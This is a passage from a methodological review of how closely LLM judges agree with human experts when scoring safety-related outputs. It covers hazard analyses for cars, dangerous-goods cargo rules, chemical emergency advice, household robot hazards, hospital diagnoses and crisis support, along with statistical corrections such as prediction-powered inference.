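The test was run on ten datasets with six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one type of prompt. Results depended a good deal on the question, so it makes sense to run the test separately for each criterion. For example, when rating images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on colour features but had trouble with asymmetry and irregular borders.

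The margin makes the test more lenient than it may sound. Suppose the expert is at least as close to the other experts on 70% of the HARAs and the judge on only 60%. With a margin of 0.2 and a few hundred HARAs, the judge can still win. That leniency may be reasonable when mistakes do little harm. A smaller margin would be safer for safety documents. Calderon and colleagues also suggest requiring wins against more than half of the experts in high-stakes fields.

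A bigger problem for safety work is that the test rewards closeness to the other experts. In the panel that scored a HARA at 82, 80, 78, 75 and 40, the fifth engineer had noticed that unintended braking was missing. A judge that also misses the omission and gives 79 is on average about 2 points away from the first four engineers, while the fifth is about 39 points away. The judge wins this comparison because it made the same mistake as the majority. Researchers should therefore check who was right on documents where one expert's score was far from the others.

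The test also requires the same people to score all the documents, which is often impractical for long ones. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its version of the test repeatedly draws a random sample of the documents, picks three human scores for each, and replaces one of the three with the judge's. The judge passes if disagreement in the resulting panels is no more than 10% higher than in the all-human ones. About 100 documents are often enough.

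Researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. When each model could use whichever prompt worked best, the number rose to 95. Part of that increase may be luck, since a model with several attempts has more chances to pass.

One dataset of images also had known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether passing was related to accuracy. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but recognising objects in small photographs is very different from judging a hazard analysis.

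They advise against using the test when agreement among the human raters is below 0.2 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. In their simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. If the experts barely agree with each other, replacing one of them with random answers makes agreement only slightly worse. It is better to find out why the experts disagree before testing any judge.

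### Correcting many judge scores with a few expert scores

A judge that fails such a test can still be useful if researchers only need a system's average score. They can have the judge score many outputs, have experts score a few of them, and use the difference between the two sets of scores on those few to correct the judge's average. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Calderon and colleagues cite work on such corrections, including that of Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023).

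In an invented example, a judge gives 200 HARAs from one system an average score of 82. Experts and the judge both score 20 other HARAs from the same system, and the experts' scores average 9 points lower than the judge's. The corrected average is 82 − 9 = 73.

Its uncertainty has two sources, because both the judge's average and the correction come from samples. Let the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 10, and let the difference between expert and judge have a standard deviation of 8. The standard error is then

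√(10² / 200 + 8² / 20) = √(0.5 + 3.2) = 1.9.

If the researchers ignored the judge and averaged the 20 expert scores, which have a standard deviation of 11, the standard error would be 11 / √20 = 2.5. Without the judge, the experts would have to score 33 HARAs instead of 20 to reduce it to 1.9, so using the judge saves them 13 readings. This is useful, but far from enough to replace the panel. Scoring thousands more HARAs with the judge would barely reduce the error, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 20 that the experts read.

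The correction is valid only if the 20 HARAs are drawn at random from the same population as the other 200. Suppose the judge scores long HARAs 15 points too high and short ones 3 points too high, and half of the 200 are long. The right correction is 9 points. But if the experts choose only short HARAs because they take less time to read, the researchers will subtract 3 points and report 79 instead of 73. The standard error would not show this mistake. Choosing the HARAs with the most surprising scores would cause a similar problem, unless the researchers adjust for how they chose them.

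The gain also depends on how closely the judge's scores correlate with the experts'. The standard deviations above imply a correlation of about 0.71. With the same spread of scores, a correlation of 0.5 would give a standard error of 2.5, the same as without the judge, and a lower correlation would make the estimate less precise. A constant error does no harm, so Judge A from the first table, which adds 15 points to every HARA, would be ideal for this method.

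Researchers can avoid making the estimate worse by giving the judge's scores less weight when the correlation is low. In the example, the best weight is about 0.71, which would lower the standard error slightly further, to 1.8. But they must estimate the weight from the same 20 HARAs, so the real benefit would probably be smaller.

To compare two systems, researchers need expert scores for both. If a judge adds 15 points to one system's HARAs and 3 to the other's, subtracting the average bias, 9, from both systems' mean scores still leaves a 12-point bias in the difference between them. Correcting each system separately, using 20 expert-scored HARAs for each, would give that difference a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with 3.5 from the expert scores alone. Neither standard error accounts for any bias the experts have towards one system.

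The method corrects the average score but does little for individual documents. After the researchers subtract 9 points, the judge's score for a single HARA still typically differs from the expert's by about 8 points. An expert could easily give 60 to a HARA with a corrected score of 73, perhaps because it omits a hazard and the judge did not detect the omission.

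## How closely judges and experts have agreed in safety-critical fields

The most direct evidence about safety deliverables comes from SAFARI, a benchmark in which Wu and colleagues compared an LLM judge with certified engineers on parts of a HARA. The Aegis study reported only how the systems ranked, and in Yu and colleagues' study a person rated the judges' reviews rather than the assurance cases. Other researchers have compared judges with people on advice about dangerous cargo, chemical emergencies, household hazards, medicine and mental health. Mistakes in such advice can injure people, but the advice is not an engineering deliverable.

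### 3,000 situations with one malfunction

All 3,000 cases in SAFARI concern the same malfunction, in which a car produces drive force the driver didn't ask for. The cases differ only in the situation, which includes the manoeuvre, the road layout, the weather, the speeds and the distance to other road users. Certified engineers wrote the original analyses in workshops for industrial projects. Two engineers then reviewed each case for the benchmark. They agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest.

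A model first describes the hazardous event, the hazard and the persons at risk. It then rates exposure, severity and controllability, which determine the ASIL, and writes a safety goal. Wu and colleagues compared the ratings with the engineers' labels automatically. For the text they used Qwen3.6-Max as a judge. It received the situation, the engineers' version and the model's version, and gave a score from 1 to 5 on each of four criteria:

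- Hazard logic: does the hazardous event have a sound causal chain and fit the situation?
- Physical consequences: does the hazard match the consequences in the reference?
- Persons at risk: does the answer include everyone who could be hurt?
- Safety goal: does the goal preserve the intended safety objective?

To check the judge, certified ISO 26262 engineers rated 180 of the outputs. Their ratings correlated with the judge's scores as follows:

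| Criterion | Spearman | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard logic | 0.807 | 0.890 | 0.876 |
| Physical consequences | 0.892 | 0.895 | 0.870 |
| Persons at risk | 0.941 | 0.843 | 0.832 |
| Safety goal | 0.951 | 0.953 | 0.934 |

These values are higher than the median correlation of 0.69 in the 13 healthcare studies that *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* examined. The reference probably explains part of the difference, because a judge that has the engineers' own answer only needs to decide whether two short descriptions match.

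### What the correlations leave open

Wu and colleagues don't state how many engineers rated the outputs, whether more than one rated each output, or how closely they agreed. They also don't state whether the engineers knew which model wrote each output or what score the judge gave it.

These details matter because disagreement among engineers limits how closely any judge can match their ratings. If each rating came from a single engineer, even a perfect judge could reach a correlation of 0.95 only if two engineers' ratings typically correlated at 0.90. If each rating was an average of three, the engineers would still have to correlate at about 0.76. Most of the panels described earlier agreed much less closely than that. Such close agreement is plausible if the engineers also had the reference, but they would agree this closely too if they had seen the judge's scores.

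Scores for persons at risk were close to the maximum. When the prompt contained three solved examples (few-shot prompting), the nine models' averages ranged from 0.956 to 0.999 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the 180 outputs scored similarly high, the correlation between the engineers' and the judge's scores depends on the few outputs that lost points. For example, the engineers and the judge might each take one point off five outputs and give the other 175 full marks. The correlation would then be 1.00 if they marked down the same five, but 0.79 if only four were the same. The sample may have been more varied, since some models did worse with other prompts, but Wu and colleagues don't report the spread of the scores.

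On hazard logic, the Kendall correlation is higher than the Spearman correlation. It is usually lower, as it was for Judge B in the six-HARA example (0.73 against 0.89), but a few large disagreements can reverse this. For example, if a judge ranks six HARAs exactly as the panel does, except that it puts the worst one first, the Kendall correlation is 0.33 and the Spearman correlation is 0.14. The judge in SAFARI may likewise have rated a few hazardous events very differently from the engineers, and readers would want to see those events. The result could also be an error in the table. Wu and colleagues don't comment on it.

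The judge belongs to the Qwen family, as do two of the nine models it scored. To test for favouritism, Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 score these two models' outputs as well. The two judges' correlations with the engineers differed by at most 0.027, so the high agreement doesn't depend on using a Qwen judge.

However, this check can't rule out favouritism. If Qwen3.6-Max scored every Qwen output half a point too high, its correlation with the engineers on those outputs would stay the same, because adding a constant doesn't change a correlation. A better check would compare how far the judge's average exceeds the engineers' for Qwen outputs and for the others. A Qwen model got the best average for both persons at risk and safety goals, but it also had the highest ASIL accuracy, which doesn't depend on a judge.

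### Plausible text and wrong risk classes

The models did much worse at classifying risk. Wu and colleagues measured this with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for all the ASIL classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The F1 score for a class combines the share of the model's labels for that class that are right with the share of the true cases that the model identified correctly. GPT-5.5 had the highest macro-F1, 0.261, and chose the right ASIL in 41.5% of cases. Another model was right in 53.3% of cases, but its macro-F1 was slightly lower.

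Wu and colleagues also wrote a few simple rules for comparison. For example, the rules assign S3 whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, and otherwise base severity on the difference in speed. The rules scored a macro-F1 of 0.171 for the ASIL, better than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt, and did better than 13 of the 18 for controllability.

Disagreement on a single rating can change the outcome. In one case, a car is travelling at 40 km/h and already slowing down when a vulnerable road user crosses 33 metres ahead. The engineers rated exposure E4, severity S3 and controllability C1, which add up to 8 and give ASIL B. The model differed only on controllability, which it rated C3, raising the sum to 10 and the result to ASIL D. According to Wu and colleagues, the model seems to have based its rating on how bad a collision would be, without accounting for the room the driver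 had to react.

That error was on the cautious side. Rating an event too low is more dangerous, and the models did it more often when the prompt asked them to write out their reasoning. Across the nine models, the share of ASIL A, B and C events that they labelled QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%.

The judge's high correlations don't apply to any of these ratings. Wu and colleagues validated the judge on text and scored the risk classes against labels, so they didn't test whether the judge would notice that C3 is wrong. A company that wanted a judge to review the reasons for a controllability rating would have to validate it separately for that task.

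The contrast between good text and poor classification is also less clear than Wu and colleagues suggest. They write that the models generally describe hazardous events well, but the best average score for hazard logic was only 0.200, or about 1.8 on the original scale from 1 to 5. The models often left out details such as a bend, a slippery surface or nearby traffic. In one example, the engineers described the car as going downhill, while the model described it as on a straight road. The situation as printed doesn't mention a slope, so the model may have lost points for omitting a detail it was never given.

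Models that got more ASILs right almost always got higher scores for their safety goals. One possible reason is that ISO 26262 requires a safety goal only for events with an ASIL. A model that wrongly chose QM may have written no goal at all, and an engineer and a judge would easily agree on the score for a missing goal. If many of the 180 outputs lacked a goal for this reason, the correlation of 0.95 is weaker evidence of how well the judge compares two written goals.

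### Experts who rated the judge's scores

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance*, Thomas, Shum and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on the rules for carrying dangerous cargo by sea, such as those on which substances a crew must keep apart. In one part of the test, the models answered 360 questions in their own words, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each answer correct, partly correct or incorrect.

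To validate the judge, Thomas and colleagues had it score 90 answers from three leading models. It scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factual accuracy and completeness, and explained its scores. Two of the company's own dangerous-goods experts then reviewed a random 100 of these 450 scores. They rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5, without scoring the answers themselves, and a rating of 4 or 5 counted as acceptance. One expert accepted 74% of the scores and the other 71%.

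Seeing the judge's score first probably raised these figures, as it may have in Patel and colleagues' business school study. An expert who would have given an answer 3 for completeness may accept the judge's 4, which hides a one-point difference. The judge's explanation also directs the expert's attention to the points it covers, so the expert is more likely to miss an omission that it doesn't mention.

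Even with this advantage, the judge gave scores that the experts objected to more than a quarter of the time. The two experts mostly objected to the same scores (weighted kappa of 0.79), which suggests that the objections reflected errors by the judge rather than one expert's taste. They agreed much less about the quality of the judge's explanations (kappa of 0.12). They gave the same label to 66% of the explanations, but they would have matched on 61% by chance because "precise" was by far the most common label.

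The experts also reviewed a different kind of score from the benchmark's, so they might accept a 4 for clarity on an answer that the judge wrongly marks as correct. Since all the answers came from strong models, the sample may have included few of the serious errors that are most important for a judge to catch.

Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that a Gemini judge might favour Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came first. Their other results suggest that this bias was small. Gemini 3.1 Pro's best result was 6.5 percentage points ahead of any other model's on the questions the judge scored, and it led by 5 to 6 points on the three parts of the test that needed no judge.

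### One responder and an official guidebook

In *ChEmREF*, Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta (2025) asked models what to do in a chemical emergency, such as a chlorine leak near a populated area. An LLM judge compared each answer with the official Emergency Response Guidebook and labelled it incorrect, partly correct or correct. An emergency medical technician with hazardous-materials training, apparently one of the authors, independently labelled 96 answers from each of three models.

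| Model | Same label | Judge's average | Technician's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 94.8% | 86.5% | 84.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 88.5% | 69.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o | 76.0% | 69.3% | 68.8% |

The judge and the technician disagreed on nearly a quarter of GPT-4o's answers, but their averages were almost the same because the disagreements cancelled out. They agreed more often on Llama 3.1's answers, but the judge's average was 7.8 points higher than the technician's. As a result, the judge's scores put Llama 3.1 slightly ahead of GPT-4o, while the technician's put GPT-4o well ahead.

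Surana and colleagues name GPT-4 Turbo as the judge in one place and GPT-4o in another, so the judge may have graded its own answers. They also don't explain why Phi-4 did so well in this sample after scoring only 25.2% in the main test. Because the study used a single technician, we can't tell how often two responders would have disagreed. The study is closer to process safety than the others, but it covers advice given after a chemical has escaped, not analysis of how a plant might fail.

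### Household hazards and a kappa of 0.90

In *EMBGUARD*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained small models to warn household robots of danger. Each model is given a picture and a planned action, such as watering a plant above a power strip, and has to describe the hazard. GPT-4o then judges whether the description matches a written reference.

Three computer science students did the same task as the judge, comparing two descriptions of a household hazard, for 100 scenarios. The judge matched their majority verdict 95% of the time (kappa 0.90). The students were not safety experts, but this comparison takes little specialist knowledge. Finding the hazard is harder. In a separate test, four undergraduates named it correctly in only about 64% of the real-world scenes they had recognised as risky.

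Comparing the judge with the students' majority vote made its agreement look higher. The judge matched the three students individually in 94%, 84% and 86% of cases. Choi and colleagues chose a sample in which the judge had accepted half of the descriptions and rejected half, so chance agreement is 50% and the corresponding kappas are 0.88, 0.68 and 0.72.

Choi and colleagues found two recurrent errors among the disagreements, both in cases where the model had misread the picture:

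- The judge insisted on the exact position of objects. The reference had a paper wrapper caught between the plates of a hair straightener, and the model described a hair straightener lying on a paper document. The students accepted this because both describe something flammable touching a heat source, but the judge did not.
- The judge insisted on the same object. It rejected a sponge inside a microwave door because the reference had a tea towel across the door, while the students saw both as an object blocking the door.

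A judge with a reference HARA could make similar mistakes. It might reject "the car brakes hard with a lorry close behind" because the vehicle behind is a car in the reference.

Both errors make the judge too strict, and this could matter more than the balanced sample suggests. Suppose that in all five disagreements the judge rejected a correct description, so that it was wrong in 5 of its 50 rejections. The judge found that one of the trained models named the hazard correctly in only about 15% of cases. If a tenth of its rejections in the other 85% were also wrong, the true figure would be 23.5%, and the judge's kappa on that set would be 0.73, compared with 0.90 on the balanced sample.

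Choi and colleagues call the judge reliable for their purpose but also write that an LLM judge is not an optimal method in safety-critical settings.

### A jury of models and a second panel of doctors

In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, panels of two specialist doctors studied the records of 300 cases from a South African public hospital. For each case, a panel agreed on its own diagnosis and then scored a model's diagnosis from 1 to 5 on four criteria. A jury of three models scored the same diagnoses. The jury received only the model's answer and the panel's, without the patient's records or the name of the model.

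For 30 of the cases, a second human panel did the same job under nearly the same conditions as the jury. The table shows how closely each matched the first panel's scores:

| | Diagnosis | Alternative diagnoses | Reasoning | Patient safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jury, Spearman correlation | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Second panel, Spearman correlation | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Jury, weighted kappa | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
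| Second panel, weighted kappa | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The jury did better on every measure, but its lead varied. It was far ahead by Spearman correlation, but by weighted kappa it was only slightly ahead of the second panel on diagnosis and patient safety. This is probably because the jury was about one point stricter than the first panel, which lowers kappa but not a rank correlation.

The second panel's correlation of 0.40 is also imprecise. With 30 cases, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.66. This panel had no access to the records, so the comparison doesn't show how the jury would perform against doctors who had studied the patient. The equivalent for a HARA would be a second group of engineers who see the draft and the reference but no description of the vehicle.

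To correct for the jury's strictness, the researchers fitted a rising curve that converts jury scores into panel scores. This removed the average difference between the two but narrowed the spread of results, because many scores moved up towards the maximum of 5. The gap between the best and worst systems shrank from 29% to 13%.

The researchers also found reason to doubt some of the panels' diagnoses. They picked 20 cases in which the models disagreed most with the first panel and asked their most senior doctors to decide. When the jury scored the models and the original panels against the senior doctors' diagnoses, 9 of the 10 models did better than the panels. The researchers had selected these cases for disagreement, and the senior doctors could see both sides' diagnoses, so the result doesn't show that models are generally better than the panels. But it does show that in reference-anchored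 judging, a judge that closely follows a wrong reference will mark down the better answer.

### Crisis support and lenient measures

In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how language models respond to people in crisis, three judges decide by majority whether a response meets each criterion of a rubric. Three licensed clinicians labelled the responses for 75 tasks. The judges' majority decision agreed with the individual clinicians at an average kappa of 0.73, while the clinicians agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.64.

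The researchers warn against concluding that the judges are more expert than the clinicians, because a majority of three is less noisy than one person. The judges' majority had a still higher kappa with the clinicians' majority, at 0.82. The researchers also tried 455 combinations of three judges and kept the one that agreed best with these same clinicians. Some of its lead may therefore be luck, and testing the same judges on new tasks would show how much.

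A lenient definition of agreement can also make a judge look good. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), which concerns case reports on rare diseases, counts a judge and a clinician as agreeing if their scores differ by no more than two points on a ten-point scale. By this definition, two raters who chose whole numbers from 1 to 10 at random would agree 44% of the time. If they chose at random from 6 to 10, the range that raters of mostly good reports might use, they would agree 76% of the time. *MedCaseAgent* sensibly reports a weighted kappa and an intraclass correlation as well.

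### Dietitians and psychologists in 2024

An older comparison gave the judge neither a reference nor a detailed rubric. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) recruited ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists for *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. For each of 25 questions in their field, the experts read one answer by GPT-4o and one by GPT-3.5 Turbo, in random order, and chose the better one. GPT-4, as the judge, compared the same pairs.

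GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time, while the dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time. For the psychologists, the figures were 60% and 72%. These gaps are considerable, given that chance agreement would be 50%. They are also wider than the gap in GDPval, where the judge agreed with the experts 66% of the time and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised agreement to 68% and 64%, but with 25 questions, a four-point gain is a difference of one question. The same instruction lowered agreement with the psychologists on clarity from 70% to 40%.

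The written reasons are more informative than the percentages. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave someone a probable diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems and focused on whether an answer followed the instructions. It also tended to equate clarity with detail, while the experts preferred short answers that a client could follow. When Szymanski and colleagues repeated the comparison with laypeople, GPT-4 agreed with the laypeople more than with the experts.

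GPT-4 is now far behind current models, so these percentages are mainly of historical interest. The preference for detail could still be a problem for HARAs, where a long list of hazardous events can look thorough but omit unintended braking.

### The results side by side

| Study | What the judge scored | Human raters | Blinding | Sample | Reference | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
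| Wu and colleagues | Text in a HARA | Certified engineers, number not stated | Not stated | 180 outputs | Engineers' text | Spearman correlation | 0.81 to 0.95 |
| Thomas and colleagues | Answers about dangerous cargo | Two in-house experts | Saw the judge's scores first | 100 scores | Not stated | Share of scores accepted | 74% and 71% |
| Surana and colleagues | Advice on chemical emergencies | One technician | Worked independently of the judge | 96 answers per model | Official guidebook | Same label | 76% to 95% |
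| Choi and colleagues | Descriptions of household hazards | Three students | Worked separately; otherwise not stated | 100 scenarios | Written hazard | Cohen's kappa with the majority | 0.90 |
| *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* | Diagnoses | Panels of two specialists | Jury did not know the model; not stated for the panels | 300 cases | Panel's diagnosis | Spearman correlation | 0.52 to 0.68 |
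| *DistressBench* | Crisis support | Three clinicians | Worked separately; otherwise not stated | 75 tasks | Rubric only | Cohen's kappa with individuals | 0.73 |
| Szymanski and colleagues | Advice on diet and mental health | Ten dietitians and ten psychologists | Random order; otherwise not stated | 25 questions per field | None | Same preference | 64% and 60% |

Agreement seems to be highest when the judge has a reference and a narrow question, such as whether two descriptions name the same hazard. It was lowest when GPT-4 had to choose the better of two answers without a reference. This fits the earlier results, in which automated graders agreed with experts far more often on specific criteria than on which of two documents was better.

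A reference answer isn't enough on its own. The hospital jury had one and still reached only 0.52 on patient safety, which requires judging what would happen to the patient if the doctors followed the wrong diagnosis. The severity and controllability ratings in a HARA require a similar judgement about consequences. The judges in *DistressBench*, however, agreed well with clinicians without a reference answer, perhaps because each criterion needed only a yes or a no.

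The numbers in the last column can't be ranked. A correlation of 0.81 isn't affected by a constant difference in strictness, an acceptance rate of 74% allows for several defensible scores, and a kappa of 0.90 depends partly on how the researchers chose the sample. The judges were also released over a span of about three years, from GPT-4 to models from 2026, so some of the differences in agreement may come from better models rather than better instructions.

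The evidence on engineering deliverables is narrower than the table suggests, since only Wu and colleagues tested an engineering deliverable, and their results cover a single malfunction in cars. To find out how much the reference contributes, researchers could have the same judge score the same HARAs with and without it. They could then compare both sets of scores with those of engineers who had seen neither the reference nor the judge's scores.
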